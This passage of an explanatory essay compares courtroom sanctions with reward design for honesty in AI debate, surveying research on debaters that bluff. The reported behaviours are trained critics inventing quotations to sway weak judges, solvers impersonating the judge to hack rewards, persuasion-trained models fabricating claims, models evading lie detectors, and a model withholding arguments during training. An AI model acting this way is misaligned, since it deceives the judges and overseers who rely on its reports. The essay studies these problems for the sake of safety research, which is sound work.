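| Reputation | Usually not from the judge's point of view | No | No, if the judge keeps no record | No |

Rules of candor are the easiest to copy, since a developer can write them into the judge's instructions. But they would share the weakness of Rule 3.3, which mostly leaves unhelpful facts for the opponent to bring out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do without breaking such rules. In the protocol it studies, one debater, Alice, reports a long series of probabilities and the other, Bob, can challenge any that look wrong, but the judge tolerates small errors.

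Alice can use that tolerance to tilt each report slightly. She still wins, and the verdict is still correct, but the transcript also carries information about a matter nobody asked her to address. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing reports across several rounds, so that a persistent tilt shows up even when each report passes alone. This limits what Alice can do but doesn't stop her from choosing among true statements.

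Reputational damage is the hardest penalty to copy. Irving and colleagues argued that letting debaters remember earlier debates would not change the best way to play, because the game is zero-sum and neither debater has future cooperation to offer or withhold. A judge that remembered earlier debates could still penalize a known liar in later ones. But in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a smaller AI model that the researchers froze before training began, so a debater's past lies do not affect how it judges later debates.

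A check after the verdict is possible in principle. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers keep training a model after deployment, regularly retraining it on the results of debates about its answers and actions. This resembles a court that reviews every statement a lawyer makes for the rest of her career. However, each review would use the same kind of debate, so a lie that debate cannot expose could survive them all. The proposal also covers only settings where a few errors do little damage, because retraining comes after the error.

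### Training as punishment

The best argument that AI debaters face something like discipline is that training punishes them. After a debate, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that moves that earned a high reward become more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. This can change the model's behavior even if the model doesn't foresee the penalty, whereas a lawyer has to foresee a penalty to be deterred by it.

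Kenton and colleagues train a single model to play both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and if six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Both rewards update the same model. When Bob persuades the judge that Alice is wrong, training makes the model less likely to repeat her error and more likely to spot that error when playing Bob.

Training penalizes an AI debater for every debate it loses. No bar authority is as thorough, and California's seldom acted against prosecutors even when a court had already found misconduct. A penalty that changes a model's weights also affects every copy the developer later makes from them, whereas disbarment removes one lawyer.

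An AI debater's opponent is also a more dependable check than opposing counsel. In court, one side may have a much better lawyer, or both sides may fail to notice that a cited case was invented. When the same model plays both sides of a debate, the debaters are equally able, and each always faces a critic. Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which they thought would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

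Developers also have powers that courts lack. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note that rewards for AI agents can cost nothing and have no upper limit, whereas a lawyer cannot pay a fine larger than her wealth. They prove that, under strong assumptions, scoring agents' reports against one another can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of. But their proof uses infinitely large penalties and assumes that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others. The proof shows that a developer could choose a very large S, but a reward that depends only on the verdict sets S at zero.

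### Why an update is not an outside penalty

A lawyer whose lie is exposed at trial may lose the case and then her licence, while an AI debater loses only the debate. That loss takes effect through the training update, so the inequality already includes the update under h. Counting the update again as discipline would exaggerate what the debater stands to lose.

Training updates also reward hidden lies as reliably as they punish exposed ones. In the base example, hidden lies win more debates than exposed ones lose, so the model learns to lie more. It may also learn which lies get caught and tell only the others. Disciplinary authorities miss many lies too, but they don't reward advocates for the ones they miss.

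The danger is greatest when the judge's mistakes are systematic. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies models trained on their own verdicts without reference answers, and argues that these verdicts structurally fail to track correctness. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that learning through debate is brittle even when the judge's feedback is merely noisy. A frozen judge makes systematic mistakes worse because a trick that works once will keep working, whereas a human judge who discovers that a lawyer has fooled her will watch for the same trick.

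An AI debater always faces an opponent, but that opponent may not stay good at catching lies. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies for lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* finds that opposed debaters can teach less well than cooperating ones. But Irving and colleagues feared that debaters rewarded together would agree on a consistent set of lies.

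Withdrawing a model is the closest match to disbarment, which removes a dishonest lawyer and warns the others. Withdrawal does remove the model, but it works as a warning only if a model anticipates it and prefers to avoid it, and Bergemann and colleagues stress that nobody knows what current models' preferences are.

A model that did mind being retrained or withdrawn might, like some lawyers, hide its dishonesty instead of becoming more honest. Buhl and colleagues discuss a version of this in which a model avoids certain good arguments during training so that training will not reinforce them. They do not know how to rule this out reliably and do not think their proposal can yet support a strong case that a model is safe.

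### Debaters that start out honest

The description so far, of a debater that learns only from verdicts, reasonably fits the search programs in the 2018 digit game, but most of today's debaters are language models that developers have already trained to be helpful and honest. Their honesty doesn't depend on a threat in the debate at hand, so it resembles conscience more than sanction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, which may also give honesty an advantage.

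Like a person's discomfort at lying, this disposition prevents a lie only if it outweighs what the lie gains through the verdict. That gain is 9 in the base example, but nearly 30 for an obfuscated argument that almost nobody can expose. So a mildly honest model might avoid ordinary falsehoods and still use obfuscated arguments.

The comparison with conscience fails in one important way, because training can weaken a debater's honesty. People in the die-rolling experiments gave up money to tell the truth, and the loss didn't make them less honest. But when a debater gives up a win to tell the truth, training adjusts it to avoid similar losses. If the reward depends only on the verdict, its honesty can therefore decline unless honest arguments also win more often.

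How quickly this would happen is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training could override instructions to behave badly, and the model's accuracy still rose. An honest disposition from earlier training is probably harder to override than an instruction, but debate training will still push against it if the judge rewards lies.

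## What AI debaters do when the judge's verdict is the reward

Training debaters on verdicts has improved their answers, but it has also taught some of them to bluff. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in August 2026, a model became better at maths when it trained against a critic than when it only had to convince the judge. The critic learned to quibble over wording, and it made up quotations when the judge was weaker.

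Experiments like this can measure whether the debaters tell the truth, whether the judge decides correctly, and whether the answers improve. One measure can rise while another falls. In the human experiment on exchanged reasons, for example, listeners did well on easy problems even though the hostile expert always lied.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Early experiments with language models mostly measured how well judges did. Two debaters who had read a short story argued over a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't read it. The debaters could show the judge certified quotes from the story, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better after such a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, and better still when the debaters were more persuasive.

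Arnesen and colleagues trained AI debaters to win in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first had to retrain their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, because it had agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time even though the adviser defended the right answer only half the time. Training the debaters then made the judge more accurate. It is unlikely to have made the debaters more honest, because the researchers assigned each one the wrong answer half the time, and a debater that admitted its answer was wrong would have lost.

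### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues let the debater choose its own answer. Alice, the solver, answers a competition maths problem, and Bob, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Alice and Bob share the reward in proportion to the judge's votes. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the test problems, slightly more than the model could at first, but the model soon overtook it.

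For comparison, they trained one solver that faced the judge without a critic and another that was rewarded for answers that were actually correct.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdict and the true answer. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because attempts at the same problem are not independent.

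The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without one, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters most when nobody knows the right answers, because developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training in time.

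The inequality predicts this for the solver. Without an opponent, a false claim is exposed only if the judge notices it, so e is low and falls further as the judge gets lazier. A critic rewarded for finding errors raises e.

### What the critic learned

The usual instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and asked it to confirm correct solutions. They included the line "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." In another version, the researchers told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solver. With either version, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so by the end. Conceding reduced its reward, and nobody enforced the duty of candor in the usual instructions.

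With the standard judge, many of the critic's objections were fair, pointing out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified. The critic also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. These lies are among the easiest to expose, because the judge had the solution in front of it, but exposure depends on somebody checking, and this judge seldom did.

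Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level the standard judge reached without a reply. Although the solver argued poorly, copying the critic's capital letters and adding accusations, its reply seems to have turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

Rewards also overrode the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers. The solver obeyed at first, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but after training it solved about as many problems as a solver with normal instructions. This also happened without a critic, so debate doesn't fully explain it. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept doing so throughout training, because inventing errors kept winning votes. In each case the model moved towards whatever the judge rewarded. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since a dishonest habit that a model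 has learned may be harder to train away than an instruction.

In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and accept that it may lie. They discard its critiques after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they think a lying critic does no harm if the answers become correct and well behaved. The comparison is too generous, because a real defence lawyer who invented a quotation could lose her licence. The plan also relies on the solver and critic staying separate, but both use the same weights, so the model that later answers users' questions has also practised bluffing a judge. The experiment did not test whether that practice affects its honesty in other settings.

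When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so fairly well, so lack of knowledge does not explain its behaviour. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably. A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may therefore still win more easily by bluffing than by convincing the judge of the truth.

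### A fine for long speeches

In preliminary runs, the critic learned to win even more easily by writing longer critiques, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The critiques grew until the critic was winning almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers solved this by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, whether or not it won. The judge therefore no longer had to resist long speeches. A program can count words without error, so every violation was detected and a mild penalty was enough.

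This length penalty is the closest thing to a court sanction in the experiment, but it punishes length, not dishonesty. A critic can easily fit an invented quotation into 50 words. The limit can also hinder an honest critic that needs more room to explain a subtle mistake. Even so, the result shows that a penalty outside the verdict can rescue debate training when the judge has a known weakness. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

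### Why another judge got worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. Their solver also became more accurate, but their judge, a small Llama model, rejected a growing number of correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solver at first, then argued against it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

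Answers could improve while verdicts got worse because training responds to the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the correct solutions, but a solver still triples its expected reward by being right. Training with even a very unfair judge can therefore improve a solver's mathematics, though the same judge would be too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

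Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems and criticize the solutions, so it had little to gain from honest improvement. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap their model by restricting how long it could reason. The word limits probably matter too, because Wells and colleagues let critics write several hundred words. The judge probably also matters, because with a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues saw a critic bluff in much the same way as the one Wells and colleagues describe. The two studies may therefore disagree less about what verdict rewards teach a critic than about how much bluffing a judge will tolerate.

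### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at the judge, without training any models. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the solver argued for its solution unopposed, and scored judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers.

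The critic raised the score by between 7 and 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge that gained nothing had checked solutions for itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding is consistent with the behavior of the weakened judge that believed invented quotations.

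These critics also seem to have been more honest than the trained ones. Their usual mistake was to approve a bad solution, and they seldom invented a flaw in a good one. They were free to agree and had no reward for winning. The models and tasks differ from those in the training experiments, so this is only weak evidence that the verdict reward, rather than the role of critic, produces the bluffing.

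If so, developers might do better with a critic never trained to win. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those the judge preferred. On programming and formal maths problems, selecting solutions this way lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made almost no further difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Selection from 50 attempts puts much less pressure on a solver than a full training run, in which the solver can learn tricks that a fixed critic never learns to answer.

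Human judges may benefit more reliably from debate than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate made people more accurate, but a lone adviser did not. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debaters were assigned sides and had no training, so these results don't measure how well people would resist a debater that had practised on them.

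### Persuasion without an opponent

Models that train to please an audience, with nobody to contradict them, show what a verdict reward does when e is close to zero. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters or users chose between pairs of messages, and each model trained on the winners. In one version it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model then looked for false or misleading content, with these results:

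| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not name the material. In their summary, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most messages stayed truthful, and Llama's posts became more accurate. With a second simulated audience, misleading sales pitches increased on average, but election disinformation did not. Rewarding models for the audience's verdict therefore tended to increase falsehood here, but modestly and not in every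 case.

The two sellers competed but never replied to each other, so the rival had no chance to point out the invented silicone. The customers saw only the pitches. Competition for a verdict makes exposure more likely only if someone can answer the false claims.

The effect was much larger in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where a model was rewarded for changing a listener's beliefs. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, the model made about one fabricated claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 training steps with stubborn listeners. It also used false information more often after training with stubborn listeners than with neutral ones. Irving and colleagues had expected something similar of a losing debater, which has less to lose from a risky lie.

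Real people can produce the same pressure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots discussed politics with almost 77,000 British adults. For some open models, a program picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, which raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on approval in reading and programming tasks became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

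But the falsehoods themselves may not persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and they became less accurate as they made more. In the inequality, g would then be close to zero for many false claims, so a debater could drop them and lose little, but a verdict reward gives it no reason to do so.

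In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), rewarding agents for a business outcome did not clearly increase how often they deceived. They already deceived 51% of the time when they had an incentive to, and there may have been too little training to change that.

### What nobody has counted

None of the debate experiments tracks how often a debater states something it has reason to know is false and how that rate changes with training. Kenton and colleagues describe the critic's bluffs from a partly automated reading of transcripts but give no rate for them. Nobody reports how often an opponent exposes a lie (e), how many votes a hidden lie gains (g) or how many an exposed lie loses (h). Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a real debate is above or below the threshold at which lying no longer helps the debater, which was 43% in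 the base example.

Omissions and true but misleading statements are even harder to find in these data. Knowing the correct answer lets researchers check whether the solver was right, but not whether the critic left out a decisive fact. Researchers could measure this by giving a debater a document that the judge cannot see, then recording which facts from it the debater states, distorts or leaves out as training proceeds.

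The training experiments also used AI judges and questions with known answers. Developers want to use debate on questions without known answers, such as whether a research plan is sound. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a correct one on such questions. Barnes and Christiano worried about obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a hidden flaw. These would also be harder to detect than a wrong answer to a maths problem.

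## Adding penalties for dishonesty to AI systems

A verdict-only reward sets S and R at zero, but developers can change that by penalizing false statements, rewarding admissions or keeping a record of past lies. Researchers have tested several such measures on chatbots, program checkers and simulated merchants, none of which were debaters. Some measures made the models much more honest, while others had little effect or made things worse. The results depended largely on how well a person or system could recognize false statements.

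### Random audits

The closest AI counterpart to a perjury charge is a random audit. A developer selects some debates at random, checks whether the statements in them are true, and subtracts a penalty from the reward of any debater that said something false. In the base example, a lie gains the debater 9 through the verdict. If the developer audits 5% of debates, the penalty applies to one lie in twenty, so it must exceed 9 / 0.05 = 180 to deter lying. That is nearly twice the value of a win. Auditing 20% of debates would lower the threshold to 45. An obfuscated argument gains almost 30 because hardly anyone can expose it, so deterring it with a 5% audit would take a penalty of about 600.

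A developer can set a fine of any size, but models seem to learn less from rare large fines than from frequent small ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models to score well with a reward model, an AI that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment. In an audit, two stronger models scored the answer instead, and the trained model received a fine if the reward model had overrated it by a wide margin. As audits became more common, the researchers shrank the fine to keep its average constant.

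These combinations are equivalent under the inequality, but they did not work equally well. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% made independent AI judges prefer the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often, while rare, severe audits were barely better than none. But in this design, frequent audits also gave the model more accurate feedback, because every audited answer received the stronger models' score even when the model paid no fine.

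These audits covered the general quality of answers. Wang and colleagues also tested honesty directly, in models trained without audits, by asking them about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. Models trained on a reward model that favoured confident detail made up facts in 97–100% of these tests. Models trained on one that favoured displays of diligence did so in 17% and 30%, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A penalty for false statements might have a similar side effect, because a debater that says very little is unlikely to incur it.

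The choice of what to audit also affects whether a model has reason to report honestly. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and an auditor that concentrates on the factors the model calls important. The model can then do better by calling nothing important, and so escaping the audit, than by reporting accurately. Random selection avoids this problem, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, random audits were as effective per audit as those aimed at suspicious answers.

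### When nobody can establish the truth

A program can enforce a word limit, but fining lies requires an auditor who can recognize them. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of lies and also 20% of honest statements. Lying then raises the chance of failing an audit by only 60 percentage points, and with a 5% chance of being audited, the fine must exceed 300 to deter lying. An auditor who is guessing flags lies and honest statements equally often, so no fine gives the debater a reason to be honest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses the same difference in its formula for a model's incentive to behave, multiplying the audit probability by the checker's rate of correct alarms minus its rate of false alarms.

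Developers could audit only the debates with known answers, but that would help with other debates only if debaters behaved the same way when nobody could check them.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a checker can verify only one of two answers. A model was asked whether a Python program was correct. If it reported a bug, it had to give an input that made the program fail, which a computer could test. Tests cannot show that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" earned a fixed reward, b, without being checked. A model that bluffed by calling a faulty program correct therefore always received b. Looking for the bug earned r only if the model's input made the program fail, which happened with probability p.

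Honesty earns a higher average reward when p × r is greater than b. One model's examples worked 73.5% of the time before training, so the reward for finding a bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing. Across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school maths, no model trained above this threshold ended up mostly bluffing. But at three times the threshold, two models called about half of the correct programs faulty. Too large a reward for finding faults can produce false accusations, much like those made by the critic that Wells and colleagues trained.

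Accurate checking also helped beyond its effect on the average payment. Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that at first paid the same amount on average, but whose payments didn't depend on whether the model's work was valid. In one set of logic puzzles, with rewards set slightly below the threshold, four models trained with the real checker began to bluff more, then recovered as they got better at the honest task. They ended up 68–85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

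### Cross-examining a saved copy

Changing the rules of the debate can make lying less attractive even when the judge doesn't know the answer. Barnes and colleagues devised the cross-examination of saved copies largely to stop dishonest debaters from changing what their words meant. In one of their examples, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. A dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the first step is true but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the first step is false. When either step is challenged, the debater can switch to the meaning that supports it.

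A copy of the debater saved before the attack began cannot tell which meaning is safe. Whichever one it gives, the opponent can attack the step that fails under that meaning. The opponent can also ask several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers.

Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a debater should lose the whole debate if there is compelling evidence that it lied. This rule maximizes h, and cross-examination raises e. Together they could make lying a losing strategy without any outside penalty. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It thought cross-examination looked promising in the examples it tried.

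A debater can still evade a question, for instance by insisting that it is badly framed. The team hoped this would backfire, because the opponent could show the judge the refusal to answer whenever the debater tried to rely on the disputed claim. But the team suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. Cross-examination also does little against the selective but accurate claims that Holland and colleagues describe.

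### Making it cheaper to concede

Courts sometimes go easier on lawyers who promptly admit a false statement. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a similar incentive for debaters to concede. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one. A debater gains 1 point for defeating an argument, loses 2 if its own argument is defeated, and scores 0 for conceding.

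Suppose a losing debater has run out of honest replies but has a lie that would convince the judge for one turn. The debater earns 1 point for the lie, then loses 2 if the opponent refutes it. If q is the chance of a successful refutation, the lie's expected value is 1 − 2q points, so conceding is better when q is above one half. If the debater lost only 1 point for being refuted, the expected value would be 1 − q, which is never negative, so the debater would have no reason to concede. Points also accumulate over the debate, so a debater that has already lied once still gains by stopping.

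Demski argued that zero-sum debate always needs a dishonest player, because once one side has given the best answer, the other must find a plausible lie. A developer that penalized lying would then be punishing a debater for doing what the game requires. If debaters can concede without penalty, a developer could penalize any lie it detected. This argument is weaker against the 2018 design, in which both debaters may give the same true answer.

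Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that ordinary zero-sum debate already rewards honesty. He argued that if dishonest replies eventually run out, the honest side gets the last word and wins. If every true argument has a convincing false rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can tell honesty from dishonesty. He added that Demski's payoffs could make matters worse, because a debater might concede to a lie rather than risk losing 2 points if another lie defeated its refutation. Demski accepted that he had given little argument for preferring his scoring.

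Shah's objection is convincing as applied to ideal debaters. Real debaters make mistakes, and Demski noted that zero-sum scoring then encourages a losing debater to lie in case the opponent misses it. His payoffs remove that incentive when the opponent is likely to refute the lie, but they don't help with obfuscated arguments, which opponents seldom refute.

### Rewarding admissions

In December 2025 OpenAI described a method called confessions, in which a model answers and then writes a report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the answer. The nearest human equivalent is a lawyer's duty to correct earlier false statements, although a lawyer who does so risks punishment.

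If AI systems aren't rewarded separately for candour, how candid they become may depend on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied more widely, from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme test, copies of a single half-trained model ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of their failures, although only the randomness in the rest of their training differed.

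On average, training reduced candour only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half of the models became more candid. Training models with a reward that doesn't measure honesty does not necessarily make them less honest, at least when a program checks the answers and a false claim of success earns nothing. A debate judge can be fooled, so a reward based only on the verdict could give debaters more reason to hide their failures. Feng and colleagues narrowed the range by penalizing changes from the original model's behaviour on failed puzzles, though their small models then solved fewer puzzles.

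There is some evidence that honesty learned on questions with known answers can carry over to other settings. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then reported truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, it admitted the goal in nearly all the runs that had one and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the others.

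The model still pursued the secret goals about as often as before. In the inequality, an admission raises d, the chance of later discovery, which deters a lie only if a penalty follows. Suppose admissions raised d in the base example from 10% to 50%. The outside penalty needed to deter the lie would fall from about 24 to about 14, but with no penalty, lying would be as advantageous as before. Yet punishing a model for what it admits gives it a reason not to admit anything. OpenAI's method avoids this by not punishing admissions.

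### Lie detectors in training

A developer may be able to detect a lie without asking the model to admit it. In one of the logic-puzzle experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could still identify the right answer after the models had learned to bluff. A detector of this kind looks for signs that a model is contradicting what it represents as true, so it might work even on questions that no auditor can answer. But developers first have to train the detector on lies they can identify.

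In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector and used it to help train other models. Their data had about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks a company's AI system whether anything unusual has happened. The system has a record showing that it recommended unsuitable material to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident. The researchers scored a truthful answer 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. Missed lies scored highest because the researchers assumed that raters prefer a lie they do not notice.

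If the detector were equally likely to catch every lie, honesty would pay better on average whenever it caught more than a third of them. In practice a much better detector was necessary, because training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of becoming honest. The results depended on the detector and on the training method:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies after training |
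|---|---|---|
| Learning by trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Learning by trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Learning only from prepared pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

With the first method, honesty collapsed once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. The second was less sensitive to the detection rate, and lies stayed below 25% at realistic rates. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies and checking the result with a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

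The researchers used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and they do not know whether the method would work on much larger ones. The lies in their experiments also directly contradicted information the model had been given. Such a detector might miss a debater that misleads with true statements.

### Reputation for AI merchants

An online marketplace gives AI systems the lasting identity that a debater usually lacks. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where AI merchants wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Each merchant saw some of a product's true features and could add more. Even when merchants were instructed to be honest, 63–80% of the features they added had no basis in the product's records. No rewording of the instruction reliably fixed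 this.

The simulated platform has no data on which claims are false, only on how many customers complain, and about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. It therefore applies no penalty for complaint rates up to 7.5%, and lowers the merchant's star rating in proportion to anything above that. A merchant with a 20% complaint rate, for example, is penalized for 12.5 percentage points. A lower rating reduces sales. The penalty for a given excess is up to 4.6 times as severe for a top-rated merchant as for one with the lowest rating, because customers scrutinize trusted sellers less and so complain less about the same lie.

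Honest merchants kept all their sales with the allowance for mistaken complaints, but lost 9% of them under a strong fixed penalty on every complaint. Bar discipline has no automatic allowance for mistaken complaints.

The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but on its own it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues then added a short note after any round in which a merchant's rating fell, asking the merchant to reconsider recent behaviour that might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note did not mention honesty. When the merchants also kept the lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect.

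Explaining the rule was not enough either. In another version, the merchants' instructions stated in every round that fabrication leads to a lower rating and lost sales. The merchants often mentioned this in their reasoning, but fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% when they received the reflection note after a loss. Lawyers are supposed to be deterred by penalties they have only heard about, whereas these models mostly fabricated less only after they had incurred a loss and been prompted to connect it with their own conduct.

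The experiment did not retrain the merchants, so they could change only by responding to what they read, unlike debaters in training. The penalty also depends on somebody discovering the lie. The complaint system fails when misled customers complain little more often than satisfied ones, and a judge who never learns the answer to a debated question has no grounds for complaint.

### Retraining after the verdict

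The safety case by Buhl and colleagues comes closest to permanent bar discipline because its retraining is continued. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed data centre for, say, 12 hours, does what would take humans one or two weeks, and then sends out a research paper. A debate audits every action the agent takes.

Before using the paper, the developer would have it debated several times and accept it only if it passed every time. If one debate passed a false paper 30% of the time, three independent debates would all pass it 2.7% of the time. That calculation fails if the judge has a blind spot that affects all three.

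The safety case depends on four claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies, those strategies are mostly honest, the model stays honest in use, and the few remaining errors do not cause unacceptable harm. Retraining supports the third claim. The fourth depends on how much damage errors can do before the next update, which is at most the largest loss from one bad decision multiplied by the number of decisions between updates. If each bad decision costs at most $50 and the developer retrains after every 1,000 decisions, a new form of dishonesty could do up to $50,000 of damage before the first correction.

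### Who detects and who punishes

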